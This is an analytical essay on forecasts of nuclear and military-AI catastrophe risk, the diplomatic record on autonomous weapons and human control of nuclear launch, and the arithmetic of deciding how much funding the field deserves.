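The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, first interviewed 14 specialists to find events that might change opinions of the risk, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Participants then estimated how likely each event was by 2030, and how their forecast of a catastrophe would change if it happened and if it didn't. The median expert gave an invasion of Taiwan a 25 per cent chance and thought it would roughly double the risk. A second survey covered policies. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words.

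Conditional questions also let researchers check whether a person's forecasts are consistent. If someone's forecast rises on the assumption of an invasion, it can't also rise on the assumption of no invasion. The team dropped answers that broke this rule or contradicted the written reasons. Fewer than 5 per cent of the forecasts were dropped, but a third of the participants lost at least one, which suggests that even careful people find it hard to reason consistently about small probabilities.

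The experts were also unrepresentative of their field. The team emailed 514 experts directly and advertised more widely, and 110 finished the first survey. Few came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most worked in universities or think tanks rather than in government. People who worry about nuclear war may be more willing to spend a working day writing about it.

### Experts or superforecasters

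The same institute had found a similar gap two years earlier, in a tournament on threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for accuracy, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence". The table shows the medians from both projects. Its totals for all catastrophes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

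| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 (2024 survey) | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 (2022 tournament) | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| The same by 2100 (2022) | 8% | 4% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2022) | 12% | 2.1% |
| Any catastrophe on that scale by 2100 (2022) | 20% | 9% |

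The superforecasters' answers in the first two rows are inconsistent. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the event in the second row is much more extreme than the one in the first, but superforecasters gave it nearly twice the probability. The second question covers five more years, but that can't explain the difference. The two groups had different members and answered at different times, the first group in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A twofold difference between such surveys may mean very little.

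The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters is harder to dismiss. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) leans towards the superforecasters, but says the evidence is scant. It cites a study in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development projects two to nine years ahead. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the answer.

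On AI, the superforecasters' record looks worse. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, those in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6 per cent. This is only a partial test, because looking only at events that happened favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. Still, forecasters who expected AI to improve slowly may also have underestimated what armed forces would do with it.

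### Why almost nobody can check these numbers

Suppose that 2045 arrives without a nuclear catastrophe. If the true probability was 5 per cent, there was a 95 per cent chance of this outcome, and if it was 1 per cent, a 99 per cent chance. Someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts should now believe the lower one with a probability of:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 51 per cent

Twenty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower forecast. For the evidence to favour that forecast by 20 to one, the world would have to get through about 73 such periods, or 1,500 years, with the underlying risk unchanged. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher forecast by five to one, but it would come too late to be of much use.

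Older surveys have the same problem. Williams and colleagues report that in 2005, 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent. No attack came, but the experts had also thought that most likely, so the outcome doesn't show that they were too pessimistic.

Williams and colleagues tried to get round this with reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the median expert will say. People who judge a group's opinion well may also judge the world well, and there is some evidence for this on shorter-term geopolitical questions. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25 per cent themselves, against 2 per cent for the best third. This seems to count against the higher forecasts, though anyone with an extreme view is likely to score badly because people often assume that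 others think as they do. However, the experts who best predicted their colleagues' answers to the shorter-term questions tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

### The nearest thing to a forecast about military AI

No published forecast seems to isolate how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear or great-power war. The 2022 tournament had separate questions on AI and nuclear weapons, and a war that AI helped to start could fall under either.

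For one policy in the 2024 survey, participants imagined that the five recognised nuclear powers had agreed on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and had stopped using high-risk AI there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. About a fifth of the experts thought it would make no difference, and none thought it would increase the risk.

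AI's full share of the risk could be larger than these figures, because the policy would leave conventional drones, targeting software and the arsenals of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea untouched. It could also be smaller, because the experts may have overestimated the effects of policies in general. Multiplying their median estimates for the survey's six general policies implies a 65 per cent cut in risk, but their median estimate for the whole package was 50 per cent. Other measures, such as reviews of how each country's warning systems could fail, would presumably also achieve some of the reduction they credited to the AI agreement.

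Two other answers bear on the arguments about how AI could lead to nuclear war. In both groups, the median participant would triple their forecast of catastrophe if a state launched a nuclear weapon because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Someone who started at 5 per cent would move to 15 per cent, and so would still think that such a launch would probably not lead to 10 million deaths. The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became much easier to find, though many participants would raise or lower theirs. This is some evidence against the argument that AI makes war more likely by exposing hidden missiles, at least for submarines.

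Participants gave all these answers between March and August 2024, before the reported use of Maven in Iran and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for autonomous warfare. A later article, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same medians and does not report a new survey.

Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked forecasters with excellent records how likely the United States and China were to put neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, into nuclear command systems by 2028. The median forecasts were 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. To count, the network had to be an essential part of a task such as choosing targets or cleaning up noisy signals, and the public had to know about it by 2038, so the forecasts leave out any use still secret then.

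Yet the forecasters thought adoption was more likely in China. One forecaster put the chance of adoption at 60 per cent for the United States and 70 per cent for China, and the chance that the public would find out if it happened at 35 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Multiplying these gives the chance of publicly known adoption, which is 21 per cent for the United States and about 11 per cent for China. Reading the published medians as forecasts of adoption would therefore put the two countries in the wrong order.

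### Questions about killer drones

Those forecasters came from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions without betting. Anyone can answer its public questions, two of which Founders Pledge has cited as signs of where autonomous weapons are heading.

The Metaculus question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* had a final forecast of 38 per cent from 124 people. It resolved "no" in January 2025. Founders Pledge calls this "a close one" because of the drones in Ukraine, but killing soldiers in battle is not assassination. A single "no" is also compatible with a probability of 5, 38 or 60 per cent.

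The other question covers the period before 2035. Founders Pledge reported in 2026 that Metaculus gave a 75 per cent chance that "slaughterbots" would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict. The forecast on the question's page, Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, was 68 per cent in late 2024 and 80 per cent in October 2025. Only 53 people had made a forecast by the first date and 59 by the second, so a few new forecasters could have shifted the figure.

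Neither question measures the risk of a global catastrophe. An assassination can involve one death, and 50 deaths are far below the million that Maas and colleagues require for one. Both questions also leave out what matters most for strategic risk. The 2035 question excludes war, so it would count a series of gang killings but not a clash between drone swarms that led to a nuclear exchange. A high forecast is a reason to worry about terrorism and crime, and perhaps about how fast the technology spreads.

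Such questions are also hard to settle. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone to identify* depends on an official admission, so forecasters are partly predicting whether the military would disclose such use. Its background notes cite the use of a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya. The United Nations reported this in 2021 as the first lethal use of an autonomous drone, but it remains unclear whether a person was controlling it.

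In August 2025, the 17 people who had answered another Metaculus question expected a G-20 country to field fully autonomous lethal weapons in about May 2031. Eleven months later, Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia outside their operators' control. The forecast may already be out of date, depending on whether the attack meets the question's detailed criteria for fielding such weapons.

Forecasters have also misjudged the politics. In response to Anthony's (2018) question, *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*, 96 people predicted that about six of the ten leading AI companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, but only two did.

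### Where experts rank military AI

Surveys that rank risks are more common than forecasts but less informative. The World Academy of Art and Science's *The Risk Landscape Chart* collects 37 reports and 11 books on global risks and lists the leading items in each. Of its reports from 2025 and 2026, only the Global Challenges Foundation's names military AI. It ranks "AI in military decision-making" fourth, behind climate change, biodiversity loss and weapons of mass destruction, and ahead of asteroids. The foundation chose these risks through its own analysis, not by polling experts, and it also funds work on military AI.

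The polls use broader categories than military AI. In the World Economic Forum's annual survey of more than 900 experts, armed conflict between states fell from first place in January 2025 to fifth in January 2026. In a 2025 survey by the insurer AXA, 3,595 experts ranked geopolitical instability second and "AI and big data" fourth. An expert who feared that AI would start a war could have chosen either, so the absence of military AI from the list doesn't show that experts think it unimportant. The rankings also don't measure the size of a risk, since the second-ranked risk might be half or a hundredth as likely as the first.

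AI researchers have estimated the probability of catastrophe from AI in general, rather than from military AI. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* quotes a 2022 survey in which the median estimate was 5 per cent for future AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10 per cent for the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference must come from the wording or from who answered each version. Neither figure shows how many of the researchers were thinking of weapons.

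### A range for AI's share of nuclear risk

Turning a forecast of nuclear catastrophe into one for military AI takes an assumption about AI's share, meaning the part of the risk that would disappear if armed forces did without AI:

risk added by AI = probability of nuclear catastrophe × AI's share

In the rows below, the lowest and highest values are the ends of the middle half of the superforecasters' and experts' answers, and the two values in between are the groups' medians. The shares of 7 and 20 per cent are borrowed from the estimated effects of the agreement on nuclear command. The shares of 1 and 50 per cent are invented to represent a sceptic and a pessimist.

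| Probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | AI's share 1% | 7% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.0015% | 0.011% | 0.03% | 0.075% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.35% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 18.5% | 0.19% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |

The highest figure is about 6,000 times the lowest. If a catastrophe killed 10 million people, the minimum to count as one in the survey, the expected toll would range from 150 to 925,000 deaths. Even this range excludes the possibility that AI lowers the risk, for example by giving leaders better warning, in which case AI's share of the risk would be negative.

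Using only the medians narrows the range to between 0.07 per cent (superforecasters) and 1 per cent (experts). Both figures probably overstate what participants believed, because those who gave high forecasts were not always those who expected the agreement to help most. When Williams and colleagues calculated the reduction for each person separately, the medians were 0.04 percentage points for superforecasters and 0.5 for experts.

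Automation might also save lives in ordinary wars, about 450,000 by 2045 on Bogosian's assumptions. If a nuclear war killed four billion people, an added risk of 0.011 per cent would cancel that benefit, and the experts' and superforecasters' figures are both well above that. If the war killed 100 million, the break-even point would be 0.45 per cent. The experts' figure is just above that and the superforecasters' is less than a tenth of it, so the two groups would disagree about whether military AI causes more deaths than it prevents.

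## What past efforts to reduce the risk have achieved

Experts in the 2024 nuclear survey thought the risk of catastrophe would fall by a fifth if the five recognised nuclear powers stopped using high-risk AI in their command systems. Nobody has yet negotiated an agreement to do this. Since 2013, diplomats, campaigners and academics have pursued several smaller goals. What they did and what governments did next are fairly easy to find out, but it is much harder to tell whether governments would have done the same anyway. Officials rarely explain why they agreed to something, and people who worked for an outcome tend to believe they helped.

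### The treaty campaign

Stop Killer Robots began campaigning in 2013. A year later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, held their first talks on autonomous weapons. The CCW has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus, so any party can block one.

By November 2025, 46 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. In December, 164 states, or 85 per cent of the UN's members, voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. The resolution was not binding, and a similar one had received 166 votes a year earlier. The United States supported the earlier resolution but joined Russia in voting against the later one.

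The convention's Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 was the campaign's best chance so far to start treaty negotiations. Before it opened, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the two countries seemed likely to resist. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The talks ran into Saturday morning, and the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The table compares the main versions of the text with the 2023 mandate, as quoted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

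| Version | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Mandate from 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| Majority proposal, November 2026 | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Compromise at about 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

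A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". The new mandate is a small advance on the old one, because the group will work on a whole instrument instead of a set of elements. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text at any point.

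The campaign probably affected how many governments took a position, since most of them neither build these weapons nor employ specialists on them, and the campaign supplies arguments and tracks how many states support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. The rise from 46 may therefore partly reflect a change in what the campaign counted. There is little sign that 13 years of campaigning changed the positions of the states with the most advanced weapons, and the American vote changed after a new president took office.

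### Human control over nuclear launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

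The statement commits the two countries only to having a human make the final decision. Either could still let software analyse radar data, rank threats and draft target lists, and a president could still act on a false alarm under time pressure. The commitment is therefore narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how a news report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), describes it.

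The statement also did not stop any known plan by either government. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* quotes Sullivan as saying that he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement was not a formal agreement.

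Founders Pledge is "proud to have funded" US–China AI dialogues that came before the Lima statement and a US law with the same aim. The law, a provision of the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Lima statement probably did little to bring about the law, because the Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved, and members of Congress had introduced a bill in April 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons.

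There is a stronger case that the dialogues influenced the statement itself. Founders Pledge not only says that they came first but also calls the commitment "the product of years of patient, often boring work", though it does not name the dialogues. The best documented is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which have brought experts together since October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) credits the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation with funding it, so Founders Pledge may have funded a different dialogue or started funding this one later.

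The Brookings participants do have evidence connecting their work to Lima. Brookings reported in April 2024, seven months before Lima, that both teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. At a January 2025 event, a speaker was "proud to say" that the two presidents had endorsed this principle (Brookings, 2025). The teams also published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped them find where the two sides' views of the risk differed.

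Accounts of the official talks put more weight on bargaining between governments:

- In November 2023, before an earlier summit, the Chinese seemed receptive to renouncing AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).
- The summit set up no formal talks on the question. As Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* notes, it left the matter to Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister.
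- Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) thought that both sides had set the bar low. Four people who attended later told reporters that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned to export controls.
- Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* puts the time it took to negotiate the statement at more than a year. One obstacle was that Russia had opposed similar language in larger forums, so China would be openly parting from Russia.

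Unofficial talks could not remove that last obstacle. They could tell American officials which words Chinese experts would accept, and give Chinese experts something to take home. That may have made an agreement more likely without being the main reason for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the governments had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing without any unofficial talks and a 60 per cent chance with them:

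share of the credit = (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.60 = 17 per cent

A funder that supported one of several dialogues could claim only part of that 17 per cent. No official has publicly said how much the dialogues mattered, so the true share could be close to zero or well above 17 per cent.

The leaders of China and the U.S. agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). By then the unofficial dialogue had met 14 times. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed extending the promise on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Britain (*China, US launch AI dialogue*).

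NTI (2026) describes a separate unofficial dialogue on "fail-safe" measures to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. At their second meeting, the American and Chinese participants committed to a detailed workplan and planned to meet again in Beijing around October 2026, but the dialogue has no other visible results so far. Fail-safe work deals with mistakes as well as the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so it comes closer to addressing the false-alarm problem than the Lima statement does.

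### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

Suppose an American drone boat loses contact with its operators in the South China Sea and heads for a Chinese frigate. The frigate's captain has no agreed way to learn that the boat is out of control. Under an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, the US Navy would announce the loss of control on a frequency both sides monitor. Lights or markings would identify the boat as uncrewed. The Chinese ship would avoid jamming the sensors the boat uses to prevent collisions. During a period of tension, either side could also announce areas where it would send only unarmed drones.

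Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS had proposed measures of this kind in their 2021 report, *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*, for which Scharre thanks Carnegie Corporation for funding. The later CNAS project, which Founders Pledge helped fund, turned the idea into specific clauses. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) suggests three steps. The United States would first declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply existing safety rules to uncrewed craft. It would then negotiate small changes to its agreements with China, and then a fuller set of rules.

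The existing agreements need work. A 2014 memorandum tells American and Chinese commanders not to shine a laser at the other side's personnel, but it gives no guidance on blinding the sensors of an uncrewed ship, as Shugart (2024), a retired submarine officer, explains in the CNAS report *Uncrewed but Confident*.

CNAS recommends rules about things each side can observe, such as where a drone goes, how it moves and what it broadcasts. It advises against relying on anything hidden in software, including whether a drone is autonomous and when it will shoot. One of its own proposals, that both countries promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, fails this test, because CNAS lists the presence of such weapons among the things nobody can readily verify.

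The workshop's participants tested the proposals by playing out a crisis set in the Spratly Islands in 2030, with different groups starting from different agreements. Shugart reports that such exercises suggest the measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when leaders may want to use drones freely because losing one is less provocative than losing a pilot. He still expects them to help in calmer times by preventing incidents that would start a crisis.

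The model for these efforts is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their navies would follow common rules and signals. CNAS credits it with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, though Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. Relations were also improving when the two countries signed it, which may explain part of the early success.

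In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Shugart points out that the pilot's conduct would have broken the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Extending the agreement to drones would cover such cases, but CNAS doubts that any such measure would have prevented the collision, because a state can ignore the rules when it suits it.

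India and China had several agreements to limit tension on their border, and their soldiers still killed each other there in 2020. They fought with fists and clubs, so the agreements' limits on weapons may have kept the death toll down. CNAS also warns that a violation during a crisis could give the other side a reason to escalate, in which case an agreement might do more harm than good.

The CNAS project has produced a usable draft but has not yet changed how the American or Chinese navy operates. There is no public sign that either country has adopted the clauses, and the United States has not issued even its own declaration, which needs nobody else's consent. After the workshop, Founders Pledge wrote that "these ideas actually need to be implemented" to make a real difference.

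### Summits and the American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported the first summit's call to action in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

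The United States had launched its own political declaration, a list of voluntary commitments, at the Hague summit. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. One commitment is to test military AI rigorously throughout its life, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's halving of its independent test office's staff in 2025. Smaller countries may have used the declaration to write their first policies on military AI, a benefit that the number of endorsements doesn't measure.

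The declaration's first version, in February 2023, included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The November 2023 version left it out. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed on a similar promise.

### A ban or agreements with the main powers

That sequence supports Ruhl's case for working with the countries most likely to build and use autonomous weapons, in pairs if necessary. Two countries agreed on the Lima statement, which was short and not legally binding. Countries at the Review Conference tried to write binding rules for everyone but could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

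CNAS adds technical reasons to doubt that a ban would work. Some existing weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy, can choose targets and may already fit some definitions of what a treaty would prohibit. A software change can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, so inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart. In a large war, each side would jam the other's radio links, and an army that had given up autonomous weapons would be under great pressure to use them again.

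Campaigners reply that the obstacle is the forum, the CCW, where the consensus rule gives Russia a veto. Løvold, who supports a treaty, concludes that serious states must now look elsewhere. Paul Hannon, responding to his article, argues that the convention has achieved nothing of substance since 1995. Governments have negotiated bans outside the convention before, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable and harder to buy, even for countries that never sign.

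Treaties that the main powers have not joined also have limits. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain many governments without affecting a clash between American and Chinese drones, the case that worries Ruhl most.

But the alternative has not restrained those drones either. Under the CNAS proposals, each side could suspend most of the rules whenever it liked. Campaigners can fairly say that great powers accept such measures only when they give up nothing by doing so, and the Lima statement is an example. Because software can be hidden, it is as hard to check a promise that a drone will never fire first as it is to police a ban.

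Part of the dispute is about which deaths to prevent. A treaty that restricted attacks on people might have protected those at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, if Russia had obeyed it, but an understanding between two navies would not have. Ruhl's approach looks somewhat more promising for reducing the risk of great-power war because it at least involves the states that could start one, though the evidence for this is a single sentence agreed in Lima. Neither approach has yet produced a rule on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia or China must follow.

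### The Nunn–Lugar precedent

Supporters of this kind of work often cite a much larger success. In 1991 Carnegie Corporation was funding research at Harvard on what would happen to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 19 November its president, David Hamburg, brought the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter and other researchers together with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Six days later, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy the weapons. The resulting programme deactivated more than 7,600 warheads over the next two decades. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory.

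The research plausibly made a difference because it gave the senators a detailed plan when they needed one, but it was not the only cause. Nunn had already tried to pass a larger aid package earlier that month and had dropped it for lack of support. A failed coup in Moscow in August had made the danger obvious, and Soviet officials wanted the help. The programme was also only part of the reason the three republics gave up their weapons, since they received diplomatic assurances and compensation in return.

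Military AI lacks several of these advantages. Congress could solve much of the 1991 problem by spending money, while an incidents agreement needs China's consent. Shugart observes that China tends to treat military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, so it may withdraw them when they are most useful. The closest parallel with 1991 is timing. If an American and a Chinese drone collided and frightened both governments, officials might want the clauses that CNAS drafted in 2024. That possibility is a reason to prepare such clauses in advance, though a funder could use the same argument to defend almost any report that has gone unread.

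People also remember Nunn–Lugar because it worked. To estimate how often such research succeeds, we would also have to count the projects that led nowhere, and hardly anyone documents those. One exception is a large programme that the MacArthur Foundation began in 2015 to reduce the world's stocks of weapons-usable nuclear material. The foundation had money, experienced grantees and a subject that governments already took seriously, but outside evaluators later found no realistic path to the programme's main goal, and the foundation decided to leave the field.

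## Whether a small share of funding means more should be spent

A donor who looked only at budgets would see MacArthur's departure from nuclear security as a gap to fill, but the foundation's results might discourage them. Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began to develop a method for weighing both considerations.

Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014) judges a cause by its importance (how much good a victory would do), its tractability (the prospects of winning) and its crowdedness (how much advocacy already pushes for similar goals). He meant these as rough guides. GiveWell thought it could tell an enormously important policy area from a merely important one, but not much more.

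Later that year Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the method a mathematical form. The careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted his version, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains. It multiplies three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

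The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. A small field scores high on neglectedness because a dollar is a larger percentage of its budget. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the equation is true by definition, because the middle terms cancel. It can't be used to predict anything without an assumption about how progress depends on spending.

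The usual assumption is that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, because people tend to take the cheapest opportunities first and later progress costs more. Cotton-Barratt cites new medicines, which American regulators have approved at a fairly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. He expects the same pattern in lobbying for a range of related policies, and such lobbying is closer than drug research to much of the work on military AI.

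MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, set out the mathematics. If the share solved grows as a × ln W, where W is current spending and a is a constant, then an extra dollar solves a further a ÷ W. Multiplying by the stakes, S, gives:

good done per extra dollar = S × a ÷ W

Doubling spending solves a × ln 2, or about 0.69a, so dividing an estimate of that effect by 0.69 gives a.

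### A worked comparison

All the inputs in this table are invented. The tractability figures are near the pessimistic end of the range that 80,000 Hours suggests. In that range, doubling the resources spent on a problem might cut the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, but by only 1 per cent where it is slow.

| | Military AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 50,000 | 200,000 |
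| Share of deaths that doubling the spending would prevent | 1% | 2% |
| Current spending a year | $10 million | $200 million |
| Deaths prevented per extra $1 million | 72 | 29 |

The figure for military AI is 50,000 × 0.01 ÷ 0.69 ÷ 10 = 72. Pandemics are a larger and more tractable problem, but an extra dollar does 2.5 times as much good in military AI because that field has a twentieth of the funding.

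Military AI loses its advantage once spending on it reaches $25 million. When returns diminish, the general rule in *Concave and convex altruism* is to fund the best option until another overtakes it. By that rule, the first $15 million of new money should go to military AI. After that, donors should add eight dollars for pandemics for every dollar they add for military AI.

If donors could redistribute the existing $210 million, military AI should get about $23 million, or 11 per cent. It now gets 5 per cent, so it is under-funded in this example, but its ideal share is still small.

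The ranking can reverse if work on military AI is less tractable. At 0.4 per cent per doubling, the two fields are equal. At 0.2 per cent, which might be the figure if governments ignore most of the research, an extra $1 million for military AI prevents 14 deaths, half as many as the same sum for pandemics.

Changing what counts as current spending can have the same effect. Suppose another $40 million for nuclear security and AI safety also reduces the risk from military AI. Dividing by $50 million instead of $10 million again gives 14 deaths prevented by an extra million, which is correct only if 1 per cent is the effect of doubling the whole $50 million. If it is the effect of adding $10 million to the narrow field, the extra million still prevents 72 deaths, however many other budgets the analyst includes. An estimate that takes tractability from one definition and spending from the other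 is wrong by a factor of five.

The stakes and the spending must also be measured for the same problem. Someone who counts every death in a nuclear war must also count all the money spent on preventing nuclear war. 80,000 Hours warns that defining a problem narrowly tends to make it look more pressing, as malaria does compared with global health in general. A fund for "AI in missile warning" could make its cause look extremely neglected simply by defining it narrowly.

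Even with agreed definitions, a 2.5-fold advantage is too small to settle priorities. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so the gap in this example is 0.8 points. The organization treats a gap of up to three points as a close call and is reasonably confident only at four, a hundredfold difference. The real inputs are also much less certain than the invented ones. Estimates of grants for military AI risk range from $1 million to $15 million a year, and estimates of how much AI adds to nuclear risk vary by a factor of thousands.

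The formula also shows the flaw in arguing from a ratio of budgets. Lee tells policymakers that if they spend 8,000 times less on AI alignment (making AI pursue its developers' intended goals) than on the military, they must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. With logarithmic returns, this follows only if the same percentage increase in either budget removes the same share of the risk it addresses, which Lee assumes in a footnote. A critic replied that policymakers need only believe that military spending does more for their goals. The same reply applies to comparisons of the billions for autonomous weapons with the few millions for reducing their risks.

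### When neglect is a poor guide

A field can be small because its problem is hard. Cotton-Barratt's model allows for this by setting tractability at p ÷ ln(y ÷ z), where z is the total spent so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time the total reaches y. If total spending must grow tenfold for an even chance of success, tractability is 0.22, and if it must grow a thousandfold, tractability is 0.07. A hundredfold error in the estimated cost therefore changes tractability only threefold.

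That is reassuring when the doubt is about cost, but for military AI the doubt is mostly about p. China may refuse an agreement on drones no matter how many meetings donors pay for. If p falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, an extra dollar is worth a fiftieth as much. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a problem is not worth funding if p is low enough, and gives the example of a perpetual motion machine.

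80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for staying away. Some of the reasons for neglecting military AI look bad. An agreement that prevents a war protects people in many countries, but each defence ministry weighs mainly what its own forces would give up. Universities also tend to neglect subjects that fall between disciplines, and a study of AI in missile warning needs both nuclear specialists and computer scientists. Neither reason explains a lack of money for making drones reliable, which their owners already want.

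*Against neglectedness* (2017) argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how small a field is, and that the weight should depend on how quickly returns diminish. The table compares two fields with the same problem and the same prospects, one of which has had 20 times as much money. It shows how much more the next dollar would achieve in the smaller field under four assumptions.

| How progress grows with spending | Advantage of the smaller field |
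|---|---|
| In direct proportion | None |
| As in Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell's returns | 3 times |
| With the square root | 4.5 times |
| With the logarithm | 20 times |

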